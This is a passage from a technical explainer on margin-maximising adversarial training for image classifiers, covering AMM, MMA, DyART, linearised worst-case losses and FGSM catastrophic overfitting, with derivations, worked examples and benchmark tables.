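| Linear | 2.26% | 1.28% |
| Inverse | 1.18% | 0.97% |
| Exponential | 0.94% | 0.90% |

Without any margin regulariser, the error was 1.79%, so regularising with the plain average increased it. Either remedy alone undid the increase, but the exponential penalty accounted for most of the improvement. With that penalty, restricting the regulariser to the smallest margins lowered the error by only 0.04 points, little more than the variation between runs. This makes sense because an exponential already gives robust images almost no influence.

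The best combination of margin and penalty for accuracy may not be the best for robustness. Yan and colleagues recommend using the smallest margins with an exponential penalty for classifying new images. For withstanding attacks, they recommend the average margin with a roughly exponential penalty, as in Deep Defense. Guo and Zhang also associate the smallest margin with generalisation and the average with adversarial robustness, partly because researchers usually measure robustness by an average distance.

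Even with the version meant for accuracy, the average DeepFool distance on test images increased in all 24 combinations of network and dataset, by factors of 1.4 to 3.2. It rose from 0.76 to 1.90 for the MNIST MLP and from 0.82 to 1.74 for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. These distances come from the same attack that the training optimised, so they may overstate how much the margins grew, as the Carlini–Wagner results suggest for Deep Defense.

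### What the second-order gradients add

AMM can also be used to test the effect of freezing the denominator. Yan and colleagues trained the MNIST MLP with the smallest-margin, exponential version of AMM, but blocked the part of the weight update that passes through the input gradient. They still computed the perturbations by repeated linearisation.

| Training | Test error |
|---|---|
| No margin regulariser | 1.79% |
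| AMM without second-order gradients | 1.46% |
| AMM with second-order gradients | 0.90% |

The frozen version achieved 0.33 points of the 0.89-point improvement. The rest depended on second-order gradients. This agrees with the previous section's algebra, where freezing removes only part of the margin's gradient.

Yan and colleagues also wrote their own version of Elsayed and colleagues' method, with one linearisation, a frozen gradient and a threshold on the margin. It had a higher error than AMM without second-order gradients. Since it differs from AMM in several ways, the comparison does not isolate the effect of the extra DeepFool steps. Both tests measure error on clean digits, so neither shows how much freezing the gradient reduces the growth of the margin.

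*Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (Tiana C., 2026) avoids second-order gradients by taking no derivatives with respect to the pixels. The method computes a linearisation from the network's parameters, then trains with extra forward passes and the ordinary backward pass for the weights. On MNIST, it matched adversarial training with three-step PGD for relative l_2 budgets up to 0.02, and with 40-step PGD up to 0.012. It did worse at larger budgets, where a single local expansion no longer describes the network well.

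## Can the true margin be increased directly, at the decision boundary?

Deep Defense differentiates every step from an image to the decision boundary, which requires second-order gradients. The calculation is simpler once a search has found the nearest boundary point, because the effect of a small weight change on the true margin then depends only on the scores around that point. Ordinary backpropagation can compute this effect. Two training methods use this result: Max-Margin Adversarial training (MMA), which Ding and colleagues introduced in 2018, and Dynamics-Aware Robust Training (DyART), which Xu and colleagues published in 2023.

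### The gradient of the true margin

Let g(x, θ) be the logit margin of an input x under the weights θ, and let m be its input margin. The nearest boundary point is x̂ = x + δ*, where g(x̂, θ) = 0.

A small weight change Δθ moves the logit margin at x̂ from 0 to about ∇_θ g(x̂)·Δθ. If the new value is positive, x̂ now belongs to the true class and the boundary lies further out. Near x̂, a perturbation of size 1 can lower g by at most the dual norm of the input gradient there. Dividing the new logit margin by this rate gives the distance the boundary has moved, so the gradient of the margin is

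∇_θ m = ∇_θ g(x̂, θ) / ||∇_x g(x̂, θ)||_q

The algebra takes two steps. Write a for ∇_x g(x̂). As the weights change, the nearest boundary point has to stay on the boundary, so

∇_θ g·Δθ + a·Δδ* = 0

The gradient of ||δ||_p at δ* is −a/||a||_q, because otherwise a shorter perturbation would reach the boundary. The margin therefore changes by −a·Δδ*/||a||_q, which equals ∇_θ g·Δθ/||a||_q by the first equation. This last expression does not contain Δδ*, so training does not require finding the new nearest point, because moving along the boundary changes the distance only to second order.

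Ding and colleagues used a Lagrange multiplier to derive the gradient for smooth functions. The coefficient printed in their proposition lacks a minus sign, but their algorithm moves the weights in the correct direction. Xu and colleagues later used the dual-norm form.

### Why the linearisation is exact there

The formula looks like the update of Elsayed and colleagues, with x̂ in place of x. Both divide the parameter gradient of a score difference g by s, the dual norm of its input gradient, and treat s as a constant. At the input, this drops the term −(g/s²) ∇_θ s from the derivative. That term is zero at the boundary, where g = 0, so treating s as a constant there doesn't change the derivative, and no second-order gradients are needed.

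Even the complete derivative at the input describes only the linearised margin, not the true one. The earlier example with k = −10 illustrates this for an input that is a single number, with a cat–dog score difference of 2 − 5t − 5t² at distance t. The boundary is at t = 0.306, where the score difference falls at a rate of 8.06. The table compares the true effect of four small changes to the network with the first-order predictions.

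| Change to the network | True change in margin | Predicted at the boundary | Predicted at the input | At the input, frozen denominator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add 0.1 to the cat score everywhere | 0.0123 | 0.0124 | 0.0200 | 0.0200 |
| Multiply all scores by 1.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.0200 |
| Reduce the initial slope from 5 to 4.9 | 0.0038 | 0.0038 | 0.0080 | 0 |
| Raise k from −10 to −9 | 0.0060 | 0.0058 | 0 | 0 |

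The boundary predictions are slightly off only because the changes are not infinitesimal. The input predictions are wrong for all four changes with the frozen denominator, and for three of the four when it is removed.

### A check on a linear classifier

For the first section's linear classifier, with w = (3, 4) and b = −5, the point x = (3, 1) has a margin of 1.6, and its nearest boundary point is x̂ = (2.04, −0.28). The derivative of w·x̂ + b with respect to w is x̂ itself, and the input gradient has norm 5, so the formula gives

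∇_w m = x̂/5 = (0.408, −0.056)

Differentiating the exact margin (w·x + b)/||w|| with respect to w gives x/||w|| − (w·x + b)w/||w||³, which is (0.6, 0.2) − (0.192, 0.256) = (0.408, −0.056). Both methods give this same result, and both give a derivative of 1/5 with respect to b.

Freezing the denominator at the input keeps only the first part, (0.6, 0.2), which has the wrong sign for the second weight. Raising that weight from 4 to 4.1 reduces the margin from 1.6 to 1.594, although the frozen derivative predicts an increase of 0.02. The frozen update at the input can therefore shrink the margin even for a linear classifier, where the linearised margin is exact.

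### When the formula holds

Ding and colleagues assume that the nearest boundary point is unique, that the norm and the logit margin are twice differentiable around it, and that a certain matrix of first and second derivatives has full rank. These conditions ensure that the nearest point moves smoothly as the weights change.

The uniqueness of the nearest boundary point matters because, when two are equally near, an update has to move both away from the input to increase the margin. For example, if an input at 0.5 has boundaries at 0.2 and 0.8, moving only the upper one to 0.85 leaves the margin at 0.3.

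ReLU networks and the l_infinity norm do not satisfy the smoothness conditions. For ReLU networks, Ding and colleagues prove a weaker result, which still requires a unique nearest point. They show that a suitable small update that raises the logit margin at that point also enlarges the input margin. This justifies the direction of training but does not give the exact rate.

In practice, uncertainty about the search is a larger problem because, as with Deep Defense, training may increase the distance that the search finds without increasing the true margin.

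### How MMA trains a network

MMA aims to enlarge the average margin up to a limit d_max. Its objective is

Σ over correct images of max(0, d_max − m) + β · Σ over misclassified images of classification loss

Ding and colleagues note that the same gradient would also work for maximising the smallest margin, as a support vector machine does, but they chose to maximise the average margin because they wanted robustness across many perturbation sizes.

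To find the boundary, MMA combines PGD with a one-dimensional search. Each training step works as follows:

1. Separate the correctly classified images in the batch from the misclassified ones.
2. Run PGD on each correct image, using its estimated margin from the previous epoch as the budget.
3. Keep the direction of the PGD perturbation and find where it crosses the boundary by bisection, which repeatedly halves the interval containing the crossing. If the PGD perturbation changed the decision, search between zero and its length. Otherwise, search further out, up to 1.05 times d_max.
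4. Store the new distance for the next epoch. If it is below d_max, lower the cross-entropy at the boundary point. For misclassified images, lower the cross-entropy at the original image.

In the k = −10 example, where DeepFool stops at 0.4, ten rounds of bisection narrow the interval to 0.0004. Bisection corrects only the length of the perturbation, so PGD still has to find the direction. This is a reason to reuse the previous margin as PGD's budget. When the budget equals the true margin, the lowest logit margin within it is zero and occurs at the nearest boundary point. With a larger budget, PGD looks for the point with the highest loss, which may lie in another direction.

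### The soft logit margin and the missing coefficient

The ordinary logit margin depends on a single rival, which can change abruptly as the input moves. Ding and colleagues found that this made the gradients unstable. They replaced the highest rival score with a smooth function of all the rival scores:

soft logit margin = f_y − log Σ over j ≠ y of exp(f_j)

For the cat image, whose dog and truck scores are 2 and 3 lower, the soft logit margin is 1.69 instead of 2. The soft logit margin is never larger than the ordinary one, and with ten classes it can be smaller by up to log 9, or about 2.2. The distance to the nearest point where the soft margin reaches zero is therefore a lower bound on the true margin. The distance found by a PGD search may not be a lower bound, because the search can miss the nearest point.

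MMA then uses cross-entropy for the weight update. The gradient of cross-entropy equals the negative gradient of the soft logit margin multiplied by one minus the probability of the true class. On the soft boundary that probability is one half, so the factor is the same for every image and does not change their relative influence.

MMA does drop the coefficient 1/||∇_x g(x̂)||_q from the gradient of the margin. Suppose this norm is 5 for one image and 0.5 for another. Raising the logit margin by 0.1 at each boundary point moves the boundary by 0.02 for the first image and by 0.2 for the second. The exact gradient of the average margin would weight the second image's score gradient ten times as heavily as the first's, whereas MMA weights them equally. Each image's contribution to the update still has the right direction, but their sum does not follow the gradient of the average margin. If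 images with steep scores also tend to have small margins, dropping the coefficient may even help the most vulnerable images.

When Ding and colleagues trained only with the loss described above, the loss became so flat around the images that PGD had trouble finding boundary points. To keep the search working, they added ordinary cross-entropy on the unperturbed images, weighting it one third and the MMA loss two thirds.

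Perturbations computed for other networks revealed the problem. On CIFAR-10, with d_max = 32/255, a network trained without the extra term had 53.70% robust accuracy at 8/255 under direct PGD attacks. Adding the transferred perturbations lowered this to 46.31%, a gap of 7.39 percentage points. The extra term reduced the gap to 3.02 points. It also lowered clean accuracy from 86.11% to 84.36%, even though the term is a loss on clean images. Ding and colleagues explain that steeper scores lead to stronger perturbations during training, which shifts the emphasis towards robustness.

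### What MMA achieved

The main comparison used a wide residual network with 28 layers on CIFAR-10, under l_infinity attacks. The 320 attacks on each image were ten PGD runs against the network itself and 310 perturbations transferred from other networks. "PGD 8" means adversarial training with a budget of 8/255, and "MMA 12" means a d_max of 12/255. TRADES is a form of adversarial training with separate loss terms for accuracy and robustness. The average covers clean accuracy and accuracy at all eight perturbation sizes tested, up to 32/255.

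| Training | Clean | 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD 8 | 85.14% | 67.73% | 46.47% | 26.63% | 12.33% | 27.27% |
| PGD 16 | 68.86% | 57.99% | 46.09% | 33.64% | 22.73% | 28.28% |
| MMA 12 | 88.59% | 67.96% | 43.42% | 24.07% | 11.45% | 26.87% |
| MMA 20 | 86.56% | 66.92% | 46.89% | 29.83% | 16.55% | 28.86% |
| MMA 32 | 84.36% | 64.82% | 47.18% | 31.49% | 18.91% | 29.39% |
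| TRADES | 84.92% | 70.96% | 52.92% | 33.04% | 18.23% | 30.46% |

MMA was much less sensitive to d_max than adversarial training was to its PGD budget. Raising d_max from 12/255 to 32/255 lowered clean accuracy by about 4 points, while doubling the PGD budget from 8/255 to 16/255 lowered it by 16 points. At a budget of 24/255, adversarial training failed, with a clean accuracy of 10.90%. MMA can use a d_max that most images never reach because it perturbs each image only as far as that image's own decision boundary.

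MMA 32 also slightly outperformed a majority vote among several adversarially trained networks at every perturbation size. But TRADES did better than MMA 32 at sizes up to 12/255 and on average. Ding and colleagues downloaded the TRADES network instead of training it under their own conditions, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the training method.

The results on MNIST depended on the norm. For l_infinity, MMA had no advantage over adversarial training with a gradually increasing budget. For l_2, a Carlini–Wagner attack on 1,000 test digits estimated the margins more directly. Raising MMA's d_max from 2 to 6 increased the mean distance found by the attack from 2.15 to 2.76, while clean accuracy fell from 99.3% to 97.7%. Adversarial training with a budget of 4 gave a mean distance of 2.53 and a clean accuracy of only 91.8%.

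Training on perturbations from a different minimal-norm attack gave l_2 robustness similar to MMA's, which suggests that the benefit does not depend on MMA's combination of PGD and bisection.

To check for gradient masking, Ding and colleagues tested 100 images with an attack that does not use backpropagated gradients. It found no successful perturbation where PGD had failed. However, stronger attacks by Croce and Hein lowered the robust accuracy of MMA 32 at 8/255 from 47.18% to about 42%. The training still made the network substantially more robust, but the improvement was smaller than that measured with the original attacks.

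### The speed of the boundary

Xu and colleagues also used the margin gradient to measure what other training methods do. They treat training as a continuous process in which the weights θ change with time t. The speed of the boundary relative to an image is then

dm/dt = ∇_θ g(x̂)·(dθ/dt) / ||∇_x g(x̂)||_q

The speed is positive when the boundary is moving away from the image and negative when it is approaching. The boundary has such a speed relative to every correctly classified image under any training method that changes the weights gradually, even if the loss does not include the margin.

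Each update is based on many images, and enlarging the margin of one can shrink the margin of another. For example, suppose image A lies at 0 on a line and image B, from the other class, lies at 1, with the boundary between them at 0.2. Moving the boundary to the right enlarges A's margin of 0.2 but shrinks B's margin of 0.8 by the same amount. The average margin is 0.5 wherever the boundary lies between them, so maximising the average does not favour moving the boundary away from A.

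Xu and colleagues found such conflicts in adversarial training. In two networks, a training step moved the boundary towards 28.8% and 29.4% of the vulnerable images, those that already had small margins. An earlier version of the work, *Everyone Matters*, also described this conflicting movement. The percentages measure the direction of movement at one moment, which a later step can reverse, so they do not measure how many images end training with a smaller margin.

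### How DyART sets its priorities

DyART adds a margin term to the cross-entropy loss. The cost of a correctly classified image with margin m is

exp(−αm)/α if m < γ, and 0 otherwise

The derivative of this cost with respect to m is −exp(−αm). An image therefore contributes the following direction to the weight update, multiplied by a constant that balances the margin term against cross-entropy:

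exp(−αm) · ∇_θ g(x̂) / ||∇_x g(x̂)||_q

The exponential gives more weight to smaller margins, as in Deep Defense, and the threshold γ excludes images that are already robust. In the example with A and B, if α = 3 and we ignore the threshold, A has six times as much influence as B, so the boundary moves away from A.

The effect is much weaker at realistic distances. According to Brooks and colleagues, Xu and colleagues used α = 3 and γ = 16/255 on CIFAR-10. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so the weight falls only from 1 for an image on the boundary to 0.83 for one just below the threshold. When Xu and colleagues set α to zero, which weights all images below the threshold equally, DyART still achieved 54.78% robust accuracy at 8/255. Most of the prioritisation in these experiments therefore seems to come from the threshold.

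### The soft boundary and the start of training

DyART looks for the nearest boundary point with FAB, whose standard version would make training very slow because it needs a gradient for every class. Xu and colleagues avoid this by replacing the decision boundary with a soft boundary, the set of inputs where

f_y − (1/β) · log Σ over j ≠ y of exp(β f_j) = 0

The left-hand side combines all rivals into a single number, so one gradient is enough regardless of the number of classes. MMA's soft logit margin is the case β = 1. DyART used β = 5 on CIFAR-10, which brings the soft boundary closer to the true one.

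For example, suppose the true class scores 1 above each of nine equal rivals. With β = 1, the expression is 1 − 2.20 = −1.20, so the image lies on the wrong side of the soft boundary although the network classifies it correctly. With β = 5, it is 1 − 0.44 = 0.56, and the image is on the correct side. The largest possible gap, log(K − 1)/β for K classes, shrinks towards zero as β increases, but a very large β would bring back the abrupt switches between rivals that the smooth function is meant to prevent.

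DyART begins with ten epochs of ordinary training. The margin term applies only to correctly classified images, and an untrained network misclassifies most images. Misclassified images affect the weights only through the cross-entropy term.

### DyART's published results

Xu and colleagues compared DyART with other methods under AutoAttack. The results below are for CIFAR-10 and a WRN-28-10, a 28-layer wide residual network, at an l_infinity perturbation size of 8/255.

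| Training | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|
| DyART | 54.69% |
| TRADES | 54.28% |
| Adversarial training | 53.20% |
| MMA | 44.02% |

The lead over TRADES is 0.41 percentage points, or 41 of CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images. TRADES was better at the larger sizes, 12/255 and 16/255. On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, DyART had the highest robust accuracy at every size tested. The soft boundary is particularly useful there because standard FAB would have to consider 199 competing classes.

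DyART's lead over MMA is much larger, at 10.67 points. Both methods update the weights at an estimated boundary point, so the location of the update does not explain the gap. DyART keeps the coefficient that MMA drops, but it also uses a different search, a sharper soft boundary and different weights for the images. Brooks and colleagues suspect that the accurate margin gradient explains DyART's strength under AutoAttack, but the comparison with MMA cannot separate the gradient's effect from the effects of the other changes.

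### Methods that followed

DyART's search provides no guarantee that the margin is at least as large as the distance it finds. Fazlyab, Entesari and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization*, replaced the search with a provable lower bound:

m ≥ min over j ≠ y of ( f_y(x) − f_j(x) ) / L_j

Here L_j is a Lipschitz constant of the score difference, meaning an upper limit on its rate of change anywhere in the input space. Hein and Andriushchenko's bound instead uses the steepest slope near the image, and was 0.262 in the k = −10 example. If the input can move by at most 1 in either direction, the steepest slope anywhere is 15, and the bound using L_j is only 2/15 ≈ 0.133.

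A loose value of L_j makes the bound needlessly small and can restrict the network too much during training. The usual method multiplies the largest stretching factors of all the layers. Fazlyab and colleagues obtain a tighter value by splitting each activation function into a linear part and a remainder. A ReLU equals z/2 + |z|/2, so a network with weight matrices W_0 and W_1 and one hidden layer has a Lipschitz constant of at most

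½||W_1 W_0|| + ½||W_1|| · ||W_0||

The first term accounts for cancellation between layers. Suppose two hidden units both receive the input with weight 1, and the output layer subtracts one from the other. The network's output is always zero, but multiplying the layers' stretching factors gives a limit of 2. The tighter formula gives 1, because W_1 W_0 is zero. This formula can be differentiated directly during training, without searching for boundary points. Like DyART, the method prioritises images with small margins, but it measures margins by the guaranteed bound.

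More recent methods still treat images or updates individually but do not measure distances to the boundary. *Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) sets each image's perturbation budget by its rank in prediction confidence, whereas MMA uses the estimated margin. Ranking needs no search for the boundary, but an image with a confident prediction can lie very close to it, as with network A in the first section.

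*ExGrad* (2026) uses trial and error to answer a version of the question behind DyART's speed formula. For each batch, it computes three candidate gradients: one from clean images, one from perturbed images, and one from perturbed images after a change to the weights. It takes a small trial step along each from the same starting weights, measures the change in the margin on perturbed images, restores the weights, and combines the candidates into one update. This is a logit margin, so increasing it does not necessarily move the decision boundary further from the images.

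## What happens when the size of the perturbation is fixed in advance?

MMA and DyART look for a separate boundary point for every training image. Adversarial training skips that search. It sets one size limit ε for all images and looks for weights θ that minimise the highest loss L within that limit:

min over θ of  max over ||δ||_p ≤ ε of  L(x + δ, θ)

PGD approximates the inner maximum with several gradient computations per update. A single linearisation of the loss gives a cheaper approximation in closed form.

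### How the worst case becomes a gradient penalty

As in the derivation of FGSM, the linearised loss can rise by at most ε||∇L||_q. Putting this value in place of the inner maximum gives the objective

L(x) + ε ||∇L(x)||_q

Training on the linearised worst case is therefore ordinary training plus a penalty on the input gradient.

Suppose the loss of a two-pixel image has gradient (3, −4) and the perturbation has size ε = 0.1. In the l_infinity norm, the first pixel brightens by 0.1 and the second darkens by 0.1, so the loss rises by 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7. In l_2, the perturbation is (0.06, −0.08), and the loss rises by 0.18 + 0.32 = 0.5. In l_1, only the second pixel changes, and the loss rises by 0.4. The three increases are 0.1 times the gradient's l_1, l_2 and l_infinity norms, which are 7, 5 and 4.

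Minimising the penalty directly requires second-order gradients, but training on the perturbed image gives nearly the same update without them. For a model with one weight w and the loss ½(wx)², the input gradient at w = 2 and x = 1 is w²x = 4. With ε = 0.1, the penalised loss is ½w²x² + 0.1w²x, and its derivative with respect to w is 2 + 0.4 = 2.4. Differentiating the ordinary loss with the input held fixed at its perturbed value of 1.1 gives w · 1.1² = 2.42. The two derivatives differ by wε² = 0.02.

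Lyu and colleagues use perturbed images in this way and estimate that doing so roughly doubles the training time. The penalty depends on which norm limits the perturbation. An l_infinity limit penalises the sum of the absolute gradient entries, and an l_1 limit penalises only the largest of these. They preferred l_2, which penalises the gradient's Euclidean length and so treats all directions alike.

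The robustness tests used random noise instead of an attack. On MNIST with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.3, the l_2 version reduced a maxout network's error from 2.42% to 1.29% and a convolutional network's from 20.17% to 14.36%. On CIFAR-10, the same noise gave errors of 16.88% without the method and 16.80% with it. These figures are weak evidence about margins, because the effects of random changes to many pixels mostly cancel.

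The gradient penalty can also be tiny when the margin is small. Network A from the first section has a logit margin of 10 and an input margin of 0.1. Its cross-entropy loss is nearly flat at the input, with a gradient of only 0.0045. For a budget of 0.2, the linearised loss rises by 0.0009, but the true loss at that distance is 10. Unlike the gradient penalty, training on the perturbed input would reveal the problem, because the gradient still points towards the boundary and the true loss is computed at the perturbed input.

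### Linearising the scores instead of the loss

Bertsimas, Boix and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Upper Bounds for Adversarial Training*, avoid this flattening by linearising the whole network up to its class scores and leaving the loss function intact. They first treat each rival class separately. Cross-entropy rises whenever a rival gains on the true class, so giving every rival its own worst perturbation can only overstate the loss that a single perturbation could cause. Linearising each score difference then gives the approximate robust upper bound, or aRUB. For cross-entropy it is

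log( 1 + Σ over j ≠ y of exp( −(f_y − f_j) + ε ||∇f_y − ∇f_j||_q ) )

The exponent for class j is negative exactly when the linearised margin against j exceeds ε. For network A at ε = 0.2, the exponent is −10 + 20 = 10, and the formula gives the correct loss of 10.

The cat image from the earlier sections shows how the two approximations differ. Its cat score is 2 above its dog score and 3 above its truck score, and the gradients of these differences have l_2 norms of 5 and 8. The table assumes that the scores are exactly linear and that ε is 0.1 in the l_2 norm.

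| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Loss on the original image | 0.170 |
| Loss plus gradient penalty | 0.206 |
| True highest loss within the budget | 0.223 |
| aRUB | 0.288 |

For linear scores, the order of the last three rows never reverses. Cross-entropy is a convex function of the scores, so its linearisation never exceeds it, and the gradient penalty cannot overstate the worst case. aRUB cannot understate the worst case, and here it is too high because it combines the dog score's largest gain, from the perturbation (−0.06, 0.08), with the truck score's largest gain, from (0, −0.1), although no single perturbation can produce both.

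Real networks are nonlinear, so aRUB, which linearises them, is not a guaranteed upper bound on the worst-case loss. Bertsimas and colleagues compared it with the loss that PGD reached on networks trained on 46 small datasets, at many stages of training. For l_infinity perturbations, aRUB exceeded the PGD loss in 99% of cases at ε = 0.01, 95% at 0.1 and 79% at 1. For l_1 perturbations, it did so in at least 98% of cases over the same range. PGD can miss the worst perturbation, so aRUB may bound the true worst case less often than these percentages suggest.

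Their other method, RUB, does give a provable upper bound, but only for l_1 perturbations. It splits each layer into a convex and a concave part and uses duality to make the problem linear in the previous layer, repeating this until the problem is linear in the input. A linear function reaches its maximum over the l_1 ball at a corner, where a single input value has changed by the full ε up or down. The method therefore has to check only two points per input value, but this is still 6,144 points for a CIFAR-10 image, so it needs much more memory. Bertsimas and colleagues report that RUB was substantially more robust than existing methods against larger perturbations, while aRUB matched existing methods against small ones.

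### What a fixed budget does to the margin

None of these objectives contains the margin. Ding and colleagues worked out how lowering the worst-case loss affects the margin when the loss is the negative of the logit margin. The effect depends on whether ε is smaller or larger than the image's current margin.

Suppose the cat image's score difference at distance t is 2 − 5t, so its margin is 0.4. With a budget of 0.2, the lowest difference within reach is 1. If an update raises this minimum, the nearest point with a difference of 1 is then more than 0.2 away. The difference must fall to 1 before it reaches zero, so the distance to that point is a lower bound on the margin, and the update raises this bound. The margin itself can still shrink, for example from 0.4 to 0.35, but not below the new bound.

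With a budget of 0.6, the lowest score difference is −1, which is past the boundary. Raising it to −0.9 moves the nearest point with a difference of −1 beyond 0.6. The distance to that point is only an upper bound on the margin, so increasing it does not guarantee that the margin grows or even stays the same. For example, if the new score difference falls steeply to zero at 0.3 and then slowly to −0.9 at 0.6, the worst-case loss improves but the margin shrinks from 0.4 to 0.3. A successful update is guaranteed to preserve or enlarge the margin only when ε equals the margin.

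With cross-entropy, the lower-bound result approximately holds if ε does not exceed the distance to the soft boundary that MMA uses. These results assume that training lowers the highest loss over perturbations of size up to ε, which a weak attack cannot ensure.

Ding and colleagues tracked the margins of 500 CIFAR-10 training images in two networks, one trained with MMA up to a distance of 3 and the other with PGD at a fixed budget of 2.5. They estimated the margins with a 1,000-step l_2 attack. At the end of training, 37.8% of the images had estimated margins below 0.05 with PGD and 20.4% with MMA. PGD training also pushed some margins past 2.5. This matches the theory, which predicts that images that start with small margins may gain nothing from a large budget even as already robust images keep improving.

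The theory also suggests starting with a small perturbation budget ε. When Ding and colleagues raised ε linearly from 0 to 24/255 over 50 epochs, the network reached 58.36% clean accuracy and 41.13% robust accuracy at 8/255. Adversarial training with ε set to 24/255 from the start had failed.

### FGSM training and its sudden collapse

Adversarial training is fastest when FGSM supplies the perturbation, because FGSM needs only one extra gradient. Pan and Yao (*FastAT Benchmark*, 2026) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 in about 2,000 seconds this way, compared with 7,000 seconds with PGD. But partway through FGSM training, accuracy under PGD often drops abruptly to nearly zero, while the network continues to withstand FGSM. Researchers call this catastrophic overfitting.

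Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, tracked such a collapse at intervals of 25 to 100 batches in a ResNet-18 training on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255. In one epoch, the network's accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5%, with most of the fall occurring within 75 batches. The table compares two sets of weights saved 100 batches apart.

| Measurement | Before | After |
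|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 73% | 80% |
| Accuracy under ten-step PGD | 44% | 11% |
| Cosine between FGSM and PGD directions | 0.82 | 0.00 |

A cosine of 1 means that two perturbations point the same way, and a cosine of 0 means that they are perpendicular. After the collapse, the direction from the linearised loss was therefore unrelated to the direction that PGD found. Measured every 50 batches, the cosine fell from 0.79 to 0.32 over 200 to 300 batches before robust accuracy dropped, so the linearisation was failing before the network lost robustness.

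A simple loss curve shows how FGSM can fail while the training loss looks good. Suppose the budget is 0.1 and moving a distance t in the FGSM direction changes the loss by 40t − 400t². The slope at the image is 40, so the linearisation predicts a rise of 4 at t = 0.1. The loss actually rises by 1 at t = 0.05, then returns to its original value at t = 0.1. FGSM always moves the full distance, so training never includes the higher-loss points in between. PGD takes smaller steps and can find them.

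In this state, FGSM produces almost harmless images, and the network in effect trains on clean data. This fits the rise in clean accuracy and means that the training loss provides little pressure to recover. Pan moved the weights in a straight line from a still-robust running average of earlier weights to the collapsed weights. The training loss varied by at most 7.5% along the way, while accuracy under PGD fell by 69% to 77% of its starting value.

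Weak attacks such as short PGD runs are unsuitable for detecting the collapse, because gradient masking can hide it. Under PGD with three steps of 2/255, the collapsed network's measured accuracy rose to 86%.

The images with the smallest logit margins beforehand tended to lose their robustness first. The order was similar in a separately trained network, with a rank correlation of 0.48.

*Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) offers another explanation, comparing the collapse to a backdoor, in which a network learns to respond to a planted pattern instead of the picture. On this view, the FGSM perturbation becomes the pattern. This is compatible with the curved loss above, because a network that recognises the full FGSM perturbation could correctly classify images that contain it and still misclassify images that contain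 only part of it.

The starting weights seem to matter too. *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?* (2025) reports that FGSM training of a ResNet-50 from scratch on Caltech256, a set of object photographs, ended with almost no accuracy under PGD at ε = 8/255. Fine-tuning was stable up to 12/255. At 16/255, fine-tuning collapsed when it updated small added layers called adapters, but not when it updated only the network's bias terms. Restricting which weights can change may make the network less able to distort its loss surface around the FGSM perturbations, although the comparison does not test that explanation.

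### Keeping the linearisation valid

The remedy that needs the least extra computation is to start FGSM from a random point. In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) add random noise to the image before computing the gradient, then take the FGSM step and clip the result to the budget. The perturbation's end point then varies, which makes it harder for the network to fit a single point. *SORA* (2026) describes this as enough to prevent the collapse, but later measurements show it is unreliable. A 2022 variant, N-FGSM, draws the noise from a range wider than the budget and omits the clipping.

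Other remedies measure the nonlinearity and penalise it. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, compare the gradient at the image with the gradient at a random point x + η within the budget:

1 − cos( ∇L(x), ∇L(x + η) )

For the curve 40t − 400t², the slope is positive up to t = 0.05 and negative beyond it. If η reaches past t = 0.05, the two gradients point in opposite directions and the penalty takes its largest value, 2. The cosine does not depend on the length of the gradients, so this method keeps the FGSM direction reliable without necessarily making the loss less steep.

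Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, penalise the error in the predicted loss instead. The local linearity error is

γ = max over ||δ||_p ≤ ε of | L(x + δ) − L(x) − ∇L(x)·δ |

On the curve, the largest error is 4, at the end of the range, where the prediction is 4 and the true change is zero. This quantity completes the gradient-penalty formula, because the highest loss within the budget is never more than

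L(x) + ε ||∇L(x)||_q + γ

Unlike the gradient penalty alone, this is a true upper bound if γ is exact. In practice, training has to search for the perturbation with the largest error, and if the search misses it, the computed bound will be too low.

Curvature penalties target the cause of the error. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness via Curvature Regularization, and Vice Versa*, move a short distance h from the image in a direction z based on the gradient's sign, and penalise the squared change in the gradient:

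||∇L(x + hz) − ∇L(x)||²

On the example curve, the slope changes by 800 per unit of distance, so a step of 0.01 changes it by 8 and the penalty is 8² = 64. The penalty is zero wherever the loss is linear over that step, however steep the loss is. It also depends only on the loss close to the image. In a ReLU network, the gradient might not change until a unit switches further from the image but still within the budget.

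Pan and Yao compared several remedies under the same conditions, with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and ε = 8/255. ELLE is a less compute-intensive local-linearity method from 2024. The AutoAttack column gives the mean and standard deviation of three runs.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 69.17% | 37.28 ± 0.30% | 1,996 s |
| FGSM with random start | 77.66% | 43.09 ± 5.33% | 1,902 s |
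| N-FGSM | 78.59% | 47.77 ± 0.41% | 1,941 s |
| Gradient alignment | 79.39% | 47.99 ± 0.62% | 5,612 s |
| ELLE | 77.78% | 32.46 ± 25.27% | 2,943 s |
| PGD with averaged weights | 82.36% | 50.49 ± 0.15% | 7,027 s |

The FGSM row looks better than expected for a collapsed network because the benchmark evaluates each run's best checkpoint, as judged by ten-step PGD on held-out images, and FGSM's best checkpoint comes from before the collapse. N-FGSM achieved about the same robustness as gradient alignment in a third of the time. Gradient alignment is slow because its penalty requires second-order gradients.

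ELLE encourages local linearity but does not guarantee it, and its average includes a failed run. Two runs near 47% and one near 3% would produce this mean and standard deviation. The failure barely showed under ten-step PGD, where the same three networks averaged 50.74% with a standard deviation of only 3.46 points.

### Adding the second-order term

Instead of forcing the loss to be linear, an attack can include the curvature in its approximation. Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *TEAM*, approximate the true class's score, or its softmax probability, by

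f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + ∇f(x)·δ + ½ δᵀHδ

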